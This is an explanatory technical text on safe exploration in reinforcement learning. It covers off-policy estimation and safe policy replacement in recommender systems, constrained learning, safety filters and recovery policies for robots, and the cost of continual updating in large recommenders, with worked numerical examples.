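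The method works only if the old policy had some chance of choosing every action the new one might choose, and if those probabilities are known. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, point out that these requirements exclude records from UCB, which does not choose at random. Records from Thompson sampling are suitable if engineers can calculate the probability of each choice.

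When a user makes several visits, the weights for those visits multiply. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two offers on each visit and the new policy would always make the first. A user with ten visits had a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving the first offer every time, so a record of this has a weight of 1,024. Theocharous and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting each click only for the choices made up to that visit, since later choices cannot have affected that click.

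### How many records the estimate needs

An operator also needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a margin of error that is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

where $t$ is the number of records, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted rewards, $b$ is the largest value that a weighted reward can take, and δ is the accepted chance of error.

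Take the item that the old policy showed 1% of the time and that users clicked 5% of the time. Its weighted reward is 100 in one record out of 2,000 and 0 in the rest, so the variance is about 5. With a δ of 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. For the first term alone to shrink to half a percentage point, the operator needs

$$t \approx \frac{2 \times 5 \times 3.69}{0.005^2} \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

records. The second term adds a little, and bringing the whole margin down to half a point takes about 1.8 million.

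The 1.5 million records include about 15,000 showings of the item. If the old policy had shown it half the time, 29,000 records would have been enough, but these would also have included more than 14,000 showings. Showing an item rarely therefore spreads the showings over more traffic and delays the answer, without reducing the number of people who have to see the item before the operator can be confident.

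Operators can get tighter margins if they accept an approximation. Theocharous and colleagues call a bound "safe" if it makes no false assumption and "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable one, such as that the average of many records is normally distributed. In 100,000 simulated trials with an allowed error rate of 5%, their safe bound was never wrong, so it was wider than necessary. A semi-safe bound based on resampling the data was wrong about 5% of the time.

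### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman and colleagues combined these estimates with a rule for replacing the old policy. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm works as follows:

1. Leave the existing policy in use and make a copy of it, the candidate, which will learn.
2. When a user arrives, let the policy in use choose an action according to its probabilities. Record the user's features, the action, its probability and the reward.
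3. Adjust the candidate. If the user clicked, make that action more likely for similar users, with a larger adjustment for actions that the policy in use rarely chose.
4. Use the records to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's reward and an upper bound on the reward of the policy in use.
5. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, put the candidate into use. Continue from step 2 in either case.

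Suppose the estimates are 6.0% for the candidate, with a margin of 1.0 point, and 5.0% for the current policy, with a margin of 0.1 points. The system keeps the current policy because the candidate's lower bound of 5.0% is below the current policy's upper bound of 5.1%. Once the candidate's margin shrinks to 0.8 points, its lower bound rises to 5.2% and it replaces the current policy. The system then begins to collect data on actions that the old policy seldom chose.

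Jagerman and colleagues tested the algorithm on classifying texts and ranking search results, using real documents and labels but simulated clicks. With accurate clicks on one search dataset, the algorithm's ranking quality reached 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the best online learner. With very noisy clicks, it kept the old policy throughout on all three search datasets. This prevented harm on one dataset, where an online learner lost about 0.03 points of quality per query over the first 100,000 queries. On another, the algorithm ended at 0.32 while the online learner reached 0.40.

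Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version that compares the two estimates without any margins. It performed safely in every experiment and often improved sooner. The margins therefore prevented no harm in these tests, although the proof of safety depends on them. With noisy clicks, the version without margins made no progress, so the margins were not the main obstacle there. The researchers attribute the problem to the difficulty of learning from another policy's records when clicks are very noisy.

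### What the proof leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the chance of putting a worse policy into use at any one time is at most 2δ, or 10% in these experiments, but it sets no useful limit on the risk over a whole run. The algorithm compares the policies after every record, up to ten million times. If only 20 of those comparisons were independent and each had a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 88%. Real comparisons share most of their data, which lowers the total risk, and Jagerman and colleagues saw no bad replacement in their experiments.

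Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, solve this problem with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Imagine a skeptic who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that a policy's true reward is $v$. In the simplest version, the skeptic's wealth after $t$ records is

$$M_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + c_i\,(w_i r_i - v)\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$ and $c_i$ is a bet chosen before seeing it, small enough that wealth can't become negative. If the claim is true, $w_i r_i - v$ averages zero and no betting plan makes money on average. The chance that wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%. An operator can therefore reject every value of $v$ against which the skeptic has made $20, and can check as often as desired.

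In a test on images of handwritten digits, this method needed 657 records to establish with 99% confidence that a new policy was better. An A/B test needed 440, but collecting half of them required using the new policy. The new policy was better by about 17 percentage points, so a recommender would need far more data to confirm an improvement of one point. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the method to records from a policy that keeps learning and to tastes that change over time. However, their estimate describes what would have happened under the new policy only if the changes in taste don't depend on earlier recommendations. This condition fails if, for example, viewers tire of cooking clips because the feed has shown them too many.

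Another gap in the proof is that the operator uses the same records to train and test the candidate. The bound applies to a policy chosen independently of the data, but training favors candidates that look good because of lucky clicks in those records, which is the optimizer's curse again. If an operator tried 1,000 candidates that were no better than the old policy, using a test with a 5% error rate, about 50 would pass, and training searches through far more. Theocharous and colleagues avoided this problem with real advertising records by assigning each user to only one of three sets, for training, tuning or final testing.

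Estimates for ranked lists also depend on a click model, a set of assumptions about which positions people look at and when they click. According to the thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a safety guarantee based on such a model no longer holds if users behave differently. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) found in tests that a method with such a guarantee could make rankings worse in unexpected circumstances. Their alternative removes any incentive to move far from a ranking already known to be safe. It stayed safe even when the simulated users behaved as adversarially as possible, but it cannot produce rankings very different from the old one.

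### New items with no records

Inverse propensity scoring gives no information about an item that the old policy could not show. Kiyohara and colleagues developed two methods for this situation, both of which aim to make it very likely that a new policy earns at least 95% as much as the old one.

The first, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), splits the records in half. It trains the policy on the first half to earn a high estimated reward, using item features to predict how new items will do. A penalty of strength λ keeps the policy close to the old policy's successful choices. After each training step, the method calculates a lower bound $\hat{V}_-$ on the second half and adjusts the penalty:

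$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{\lambda - \eta\left(\hat{V}_-(\pi) - C\right),\; 0\right\}$$

Here $C$ is the required reward and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty becomes stronger when the bound is below $C$ and weaker when it is above. The two halves are not fully separate, because the second influences the policy through λ. A final check on records that played no part in training would fix this.

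In a simulation based on movie ratings, with 800 old movies and 200 new ones, Safe OPG met the requirement under every old policy tested but hardly ever showed a new movie. This is because new movies have no records, so they contribute nothing to the estimate used in the lower bound, as if nobody would ever like them. A policy that gives new movies more than 5% of showings can meet the requirement only by improving its choices among the old ones. The same arithmetic applies to the conservative bandit.

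The second method, DEPSUE, relaxes the requirement in stages. It puts a policy into use, measures its reward, and counts any surplus toward the next policy. The condition for policy number $k$ is

$$\hat{V}_-(\pi_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} V_j > kC$$

where $V_j$ is the measured reward of policy $j$. Suppose the old policy earned 100 and $C$ is 95. If the first new policy earns 105, the second needs a lower bound of only 85, which leaves room to try new items. The surplus works like the budget of a conservative bandit and has the same weakness, since a later policy can do much worse than 95 for an entire stage.

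Kiyohara and colleagues then tested DEPSUE on 10,000 labels for Wikipedia articles, treating a fifth of the labels as new and again simulating the rewards. They compared it with a rule that follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a random new label. One-stage DEPSUE is the same as Safe OPG.

| Old policy | Method | Reward compared with old policy | Share of new labels | Runs below the limit |
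|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Plain 5% rule | 99.2% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, one stage | 109.4% | 9.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five stages | 103.2% | 10.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | Plain 5% rule | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | DEPSUE, one stage | 109.9% | 3.2% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | DEPSUE, five stages | 101.0% | 6.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | Plain 5% rule | 97.8% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
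| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, one stage | 103.8% | 1.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE, five stages | 96.8% | 2.4% | 2 of 30 |

With every old policy, two conventional off-policy methods fell below the limit in all 30 runs and earned 56% to 84% of that policy's reward. DEPSUE was much safer, and adding stages increased exploration when the old policy was poor or medium. But when the old policy was already good, the plain rule earned more than five-stage DEPSUE, tried twice the share of new labels and never broke the limit. Two failures in 30 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 22%.

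The plain rule needs no estimate, click model or held-out data. If rewards can't be negative and each choice affects only its own reward, 5% of showings can lose at most 5% of the expected reward. A company that has spent years improving its recommender is closer to the near-optimal case, so the plain rule is a sensible default for it. The rule is less safe if a bad recommendation makes people leave, because the loss then includes their later visits.

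No experiment in this section tested a guarantee on live users. The bandit experiments were entirely simulated, and the others used real documents, images or ratings with simulated responses. The advertising records came from real users who had received random offers, but the new policies were tested only on those records. In the live tests described earlier, operators mostly limited exploration directly, for example by putting random titles where few people look.

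### Harm that an average can hide

All these limits apply to an average, so a policy could meet a 95% limit while showing one user in 20 nothing of interest. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) considers several parties that receive the same action. Its limit also applies to their average reward in every round, so one party can lose heavily as long as the others make up for it.

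An operator can instead calculate a separate bound for each group of users, but this takes much more data. If a group makes up 5% of traffic, collecting its 1.8 million records requires 36 million in total. To check 20 such groups and keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the operator has to divide δ by 20, which raises the total to about 65 million.

Cautious exploration can make estimates less reliable for vulnerable groups. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial in which most patients have a 1 in 5 probability of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each treated patient in that group then has a weight of 1,000 instead of 5. The low probability protects these patients during the trial but leaves very little evidence about whether the treatment would be safe for them.

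## Limiting what a robot may do while it learns

Staying close to a pretrained policy makes a robot less likely to break but does not rule out any movement, so engineers also set explicit limits. Some methods limit the expected harm. Others check each action before the robot carries it out, or switch to a more cautious policy when danger is near. Stronger guarantees generally require more knowledge about the robot before learning starts.

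### A budget for expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a second number, the cost, alongside the reward. A fall might have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward of an attempt, $J_c$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. Engineers need a way to detect and score harm, but they do not need a model of how the robot moves.

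Many algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian, which turns the budget into a price λ for each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right), \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

Training changes the policy to increase $L$. It also raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers λ while it is under budget.

Suppose a walking robot falls on 30% of attempts with a fast gait and 5% with a careful one. The fast gait earns 2 more points of reward, and the limit is 0.05 falls per attempt. The careful gait avoids 0.25 falls per attempt, so it is the better choice only when λ, the penalty per fall, exceeds 8. If λ starts at 0 and each update raises it by twice the amount by which the fall rate exceeds the limit, it takes 16 updates to reach 8. With 20 attempts per update, the robot falls about 96 times before it changes gait. λ rises only when the robot exceeds the limit,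 so the method relies on violations during training.

Even a policy that meets this budget falls about 50 times in 1,000 attempts. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a CMDP can therefore permit rare catastrophic failures. Theoretical guarantees can also hide violations. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) write in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that earlier guarantees for Lagrangian methods let an episode under budget cancel out one over budget. Their algorithm removes the cancellation and limits total violations over $K$ episodes to roughly $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero, but the total can keep growing.

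Practical algorithms may never meet the budget. *SafeExplorer* reports simulated tests of two CMDP algorithms with a budget of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both met it on an easy running task but exceeded it on two harder ones. One of them, constrained policy optimization (CPO), ended training on a four-legged robot with 0.96 falls per attempt, 19 times its budget.

### Putting a price on damage

A CMDP needs a measure of harm, which engineers usually write by hand for each task. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general measure for household tasks in simulation. Ordinary simulators count a task as successful even if the robot would have broken something. In the paper's tests, GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%.

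OopsieVerse gives every object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. At each moment, contact forces reduce the score of a part by

$$\Lambda \max\left(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\right)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the force in line with the part's acceleration, as in an impact, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in squeezing. The weights α and β reflect how sensitive the part is to each. $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. An egg has a low $E$ and a high Λ. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and spilled liquids.

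In reinforcement learning, the damage becomes a penalty:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w\left(d_{\text{mechanical}} + d_{\text{thermal}} + d_{\text{fluid}}\right)$$

The weight $w$ works like a fixed λ. There is no budget, so a policy can still learn to cause damage if the task reward outweighs the penalty. In simulation, the penalty raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box, and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate succeeded safely more than 80% of the time with the penalty and almost never without it.

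Balaji and colleagues also tested two policies on a real robot arm, each in 20 attempts at shelving the box or pouring water. Both policies had learned by imitating demonstrations in simulation. The policy that learned only from demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above behaved unsafely in 15% of attempts. The rate was 75% for the policy that learned from demonstrations operators had recorded without seeing damage scores. Both completed the task about equally often. This is good evidence that the damage score identifies behavior that is also harmful in reality, but the experiment did not test the reinforcement learning penalty on hardware.

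The damage formulas are approximations, and somebody has to set the thresholds for each object. The method also offers no protection once a policy starts learning on a real robot, because it applies a penalty only after the damage has occurred.

### Checking every action

An action filter sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones before the robot carries them out. Oh and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Engineers compute a shield from a simplified model with a finite number of states. For example, they could divide a floor into squares and block every move into a square from which the robot could no longer avoid the stairs. A safety filter works directly with continuous quantities such as position and speed.

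One way to build a safety filter is with a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the general condition. In its simplest form it is

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. From the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to what the policy proposed.

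Suppose a robot is driving toward a wall at speed $v$ from a distance $x$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance it has to spare:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The barrier condition then requires the robot to brake at a rate of at least

$$b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

With a speed of 2 meters per second, brakes that manage 2 meters per second squared, and an α of 1 per second, the stopping distance is 1 meter. The filter's requirement depends on how far away the wall is:

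| Distance to wall | Distance to spare | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | none, but the robot may not speed up |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | 2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy commands no braking at 1.5 meters, the filter changes the command to braking at 1.5 m/s². The filter does not change a command to brake at 1.8 m/s².

This protection applies at every moment, not only on average, but only if the numbers are right. If dust on the floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 meters to stop, so it hits the wall even if it brakes fully from 1 meter away. The barrier condition also assumes continuous control, but a computer sends commands at intervals. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simple model of motion, the resulting error becomes negligible as the intervals get shorter.

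A filter could slow learning by blocking useful actions. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance. A perfect filter blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and leaves all other actions unchanged. An algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, and the resulting policy is as good as the best policy that never fails. The proof requires that the robot starts in a safe state, that its dynamics do not change over time, and that the same filter stays in place after training.

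The filter is the hardest requirement to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact calculation does not scale beyond about six state dimensions, and their simulated car had more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. A filter that relied on a network's estimate of which states were safe reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Another filter simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely in the simulation. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learning. On a real robot, the reliability of such a filter would depend on the accuracy of its simulation.

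The theorem covers only the end result, not the speed of learning. In one task, where the car had to circle quickly inside a walled square, the simulating filter made learning considerably faster because the car spent no time on crashes. In the other task, crashes were easier to avoid and the filter made less difference.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, used the filter only during training. They trained a policy in simulation with the filter and a reward for satisfying the barrier condition, then ran it without the filter on a real humanoid robot, where it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They argue that a filter is hard to run on humanoids because they have limited computing power and noisy sensors. Removing the filter suits a policy that has finished learning. If the policy kept learning on the robot, any update could undo its safe behavior, and there would be no filter to block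 unsafe actions.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Some dangers take several movements to escape. A robot that is tipping over may need to step, lean and step again. A recovery policy takes control until the robot is out of danger, then returns control to the policy being learned.

A well-known early version is Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021. It trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure, and switches to the recovery policy when the estimate passes a threshold. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, give the critic's formula as

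$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the robot fails now and 0 otherwise. With a γ of 0.9, a certain failure five steps away gives a value of 0.59, and one 20 steps away gives 0.12. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over about 11 steps before a certain failure. The critic has to learn from failures, so it gives little protection against kinds of failure that are missing from its data.

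Failure-Aware RL replaces Recovery RL's critic with a learned model that predicts the next few steps and adds up their predicted risk. People first record demonstrations of the task, of escapes from near-failures, and of failures. The model and the recovery policy learn from these recordings, then stay fixed while the task policy trains. In four simulated tasks, using Recovery RL's critic instead led to 14% to 92% more failed episodes.

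Li and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. The tasks were pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds. Over 50 practice episodes per task, the protected learner had 73.1% fewer failures on average than the same learner without protection. In simulation, the average reduction was 43.6%. The method does not limit the number of failures, and the protected learner still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes per task in a million simulated steps.

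Protection did not clearly slow learning on the real arm. On average, reward rose by 11.3% for the protected policy and about 15% for the unprotected policy, but the protected policy started higher in all three tasks and finished higher in two. Rewards varied too much between attempts to treat these differences as reliable. In simulation, three conventional safe-learning algorithms did much worse than Failure-Aware RL when starting from the same pretrained policy. On one pushing task, the best of them scored 421 points and Failure-Aware RL scored 4,594.

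A takeover also adds the recovery policy's actions to the training data. Treating those actions as the learning policy's own would bias its updates. SafeExplorer leaves them out of the calculation that improves the learning policy, but still counts what happened afterward when it evaluates earlier actions. Separately, it trains the policy to imitate recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

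The simulated tests counted each robot's falls over a whole training run, averaged over ten runs. The comparison algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method with no protection against falls. PPO-Lagrangian is a version with a budget for falls.

| Simulated robot | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 17 | 9 | 15 |
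| Ant, a four-legged walker | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 |

Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21. These factors exclude falls that occur while training the recovery controller, and including them lowers the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger factors are relevant to an engineer who already has a working recovery controller or can reuse one for many tasks.

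The recovery controller was least reliable on Ant, where 8.7% of its takeovers ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still learned to walk well in all ten runs. Versions that did not select successful recoveries for imitation learned to do so in at most two runs. On Go1, the recovery controller was still active in about 5% of steps at the end of training, so removing it would probably have caused more falls.

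### SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which combines a recovery policy with the budget of a CMDP. Unlike most practical methods, SOOPER comes with a proof that the robot stays within the budget throughout training.

SOOPER starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs modestly. Engineers can train this policy on recorded data or in simulation, with extra penalties where the data are sparse or the simulator may be wrong. SOOPER also needs a model that predicts the robot's next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty $\sigma$ is how much their predictions differ.

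Before each action, SOOPER estimates the total cost if the robot took that action once and then followed the prior policy. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(c_k + \lambda_p \lVert\sigma_k\rVert\right)\right]$$

where $c_k$ is the predicted cost $k$ steps later and $\lambda_p$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The learning policy may act only if

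$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in this attempt. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose a car has a budget of 10, has already used 4, and is about to swerve between two obstacles. If it does, the prior policy is expected to add a cost of 5 afterward. The total of 9 would be within the budget, but the networks' predictions of how the car will handle the swerve differ, which adds 2 for uncertainty. That brings the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over and drives around the obstacles. After the car has driven through similar turns more slowly, the uncertainty adds only 0.5, which makes the total 9.5, and the car may try the swerve.

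The learning policy trains inside the model, where crashes are harmless. Each simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and its final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. The learning policy therefore improves by finding behavior that collects more reward than the prior policy without triggering a takeover. It also gets a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain. UCB uses the same optimism, but here the switching rule still applies when the policy acts on the real robot.

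The full cycle is:

1. Run the learning policy on the robot, with the prior policy in reserve, and record what happens.
2. Retrain the model on all the data so far.
3. Recalculate the pessimistic costs and train the learning policy inside the new model.
4. Repeat with the next attempt.

Earlier methods often mapped the safe region first and learned the task afterward, so the robot could perform very badly in the meantime. SOOPER does both at once. Wendl and colleagues prove that its total regret over $N$ attempts grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics and depends on $N$. Unless $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, this bound does not guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

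With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, although Wendl and colleagues say that the proof extends to some others.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the engineers know limits on how abruptly they can change.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated margin of uncertainty.
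- The prior policy meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that the initial data allow. From any state, it also has no higher expected cost than the best safe policy.

Engineers can't fully verify these assumptions for neural networks and a real machine, so the hardware tests matter. Wendl and colleagues used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. The prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the prior. They repeated the test with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The policy again improved without going over budget, although a simulation-trained policy had driven the car in those recordings.

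The car could hit a tire and still stay within budget, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch added little. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, as in any CMDP, and assumes that the car returns to a starting position after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits and learning without resets for future work.

In simulation, the prior policy also helped the robot learn. With a fallback that only braked, the robot stayed within budget but learned more slowly. Policies that learned from scratch instead of starting as a copy of the prior failed to learn the task in 200 attempts. A good prior policy therefore reduces both the risk and how much caution slows learning.

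### Does safe exploration assume what it is meant to discover?

A robot explores because it does not know what its actions will do, but to explore safely it has to know which actions to avoid. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give a precise version of this circularity objection. They study a system with one state $x$, such as a drone's distance from where it should hover, and one control $u$:

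$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. Suppose the learner knows nothing about $a$ and $b$. Once noise has moved the drone, any control the learner chooses would take it out of the safe region for some values of $a$ and $b$. No algorithm can rule this out, just as no rule could avoid the trap in the earlier example with two unknown buttons.

The objection defeats any claim to guarantee safety without initial knowledge. The methods in this section rely on a weaker claim, that a little initial knowledge is enough to learn more without much risk. One source of that knowledge is a prior policy. Schiffer and Janson assume a safe starting controller, much as SOOPER does. But success in a simulator does not prove that such a policy is safe, which As and colleagues found with their race car.

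Engineers can also use a conservative model to set the robot's limits. Suppose they know only that the robot approaching the wall can brake at somewhere between 1 and 3 m/s². If they assume the lowest rate, 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 meters to stop from a speed of 2 m/s. It can then test its brakes far from the wall. If the tests narrow the range to between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², the safe stopping distance falls to about 1.1 meters, and the robot may drive closer. Engineers can use this method without knowing the exact braking rate, as long as their initial range includes it.

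People can also supply the missing knowledge, either beforehand or during practice. For Failure-Aware RL, recording all three kinds of demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task and included deliberately steering the robot into failures. During practice, a supervisor may recognize dangers that nobody thought to record, but has to watch the robot and stop it in time.

None of these replies fully covers hazards that the engineers did not anticipate. The robot arm described earlier hit a camera with its elbow because its rules did not protect the camera. A cost function that ignores the camera gives that collision a cost of 0, and a better model of the arm's movements would not change this. OopsieVerse reduces the problem by tracking damage to every object in the scene, but it cannot track objects that are missing from the simulation.

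### How much safety limits slow learning

For the system above, Schiffer and Janson prove that limits need not make regret grow faster, even though they prevent some informative experiments. The penalty at each step is $qx^2 + ru^2$, which increases with distance from the target and with control effort. The limit requires the expected next position to stay between two boundaries. They measure regret against the best rule of a simple type, which pushes the drone back in proportion to its distance from the target and adjusts the push whenever the drone would otherwise be expected to cross a boundary.

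Earlier safe algorithms had regret on the order of $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, measured against a weaker rule that could not make this adjustment. Schiffer and Janson's algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even without safety limits, no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in general.

Limits can even help the system learn. Suppose the control is always $u = -0.5x$. The expected next position is $0.5x$ if $a$ and $b are both 1, but also if $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 1.4, so the system cannot tell the two cases apart from its data. Now suppose that at $x = 4$ a limit changes the control from −2 to −3. The expected next position is then 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the system can begin to tell them apart. Without limits, it would have to vary its actions on purpose to get the same information.

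The algorithm begins with about $\sqrt{T}$ steps of small random variations around the safe starting controller. If the noise is too weak to push the system against its limits often, the algorithm switches to the ordinary unconstrained rule with rare corrections. If the noise is strong, the frequent corrections provide the data for better estimates.

The proof covers a linear system with one state and one control and leaves out the constants, which could be large when the starting controller is very cautious. The earlier $T^{2/3}$ results apply to systems with more dimensions. For a robot with many joints that makes and breaks contact with objects, the best evidence is still experimental. In a simulated balancing task, SOOPER stayed within budget more reliably with stronger pessimism but earned somewhat less reward.

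## Why continual updating is expensive in recommender systems

A recommender that learns online has to collect records, train on them and send out new parameters for as long as it runs, even if its exploration does no harm. In *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, Zou and Sun (2025) reviewed 228 papers whose methods companies had tested on live users. They list system cost and the need to model users in real time among the constraints that academic research often leaves out.

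Much of the expense comes from supervised retraining, which many sites would do anyway. Reinforcement learning adds to it at nearly every step.

### From one clip to one update

Suppose the video app shows someone a cooking clip, and the viewer watches it to the end and two days later buys the pan the cook used. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to learn continually from records like this one.

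When an app recommends a video, it has to store the data it had about the viewer and which video it chose. Reinforcement learning usually also requires the probability of that choice. The probability takes up only a few bytes, but the system has to save it when it makes the choice, and some systems cannot calculate it at all. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), engineers at Kuaishou could not obtain it for videos chosen by the company's older recommender, because that recommender chooses videos in a complex series of stages. For those records, they substituted the new policy's current probability, which removes any correction for the difference between the two policies.

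The viewing time arrives within minutes, but the purchase takes two days. Until then, the system must keep the data about the viewer and the clip so that it can match them to the purchase. These data would not all fit in memory, so ByteDance moved the older data to disk. Waiting also delays learning, but closing records too early makes the system underestimate the purchase rate. If half of all purchases happen after the first hour, a system that closes each record after an hour will estimate the rate at half its true value.

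A joining program then combines the stored data with the viewer's response. The two arrive in separate streams, often out of order, so each request needs its own key. Most records contain no click, and ByteDance discarded many of these to keep them from dominating the training data. Suppose a clip has a click rate of 5% and the system keeps a tenth of the records without a click. Then 1,000 showings leave 50 records with a click and 95 without, and a model trained on them predicts a click rate of 34%. Multiplying the predicted odds by one tenth brings the prediction back to 5%. The model also has only 145 records to process instead of 1,000.

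The cost of training on a record grows with the size of the model. The OneRec-V2 report uses the approximation

$$\text{operations per record} \approx 6 \times N \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is the number of tokens, or units of data, that pass through them. Each parameter takes part in a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. OneRec-V2 represents each video by three tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 18 billion operations per record, and one with 8 billion needs 144 billion. In Kuaishou's tests, the prediction error fell from 3.57 with 0.1 billion parameters to 3.27 with 1 billion, 3.20 with 4 billion and 3.19 with 8 billion. The last doubling in size therefore doubled the cost of every future update for an improvement of 0.01.

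After training, the new parameters have to reach the machines that serve users. ByteDance's models took up several terabytes, mostly for tables with a separate list of numbers for each user, video and other feature. Only a small part of these tables changes each minute, so the system copied only the changed entries. With 100,000 changed entries of 1,024 numbers each, this is about 400 megabytes a minute. Copying a three-terabyte model in full would take 7,500 times as much data, and the serving machines would need room for two versions, since they must keep serving users while the new one arrives. The neural network that all predictions share changes more slowly, so ByteDance copied it once a day, when traffic was lowest.

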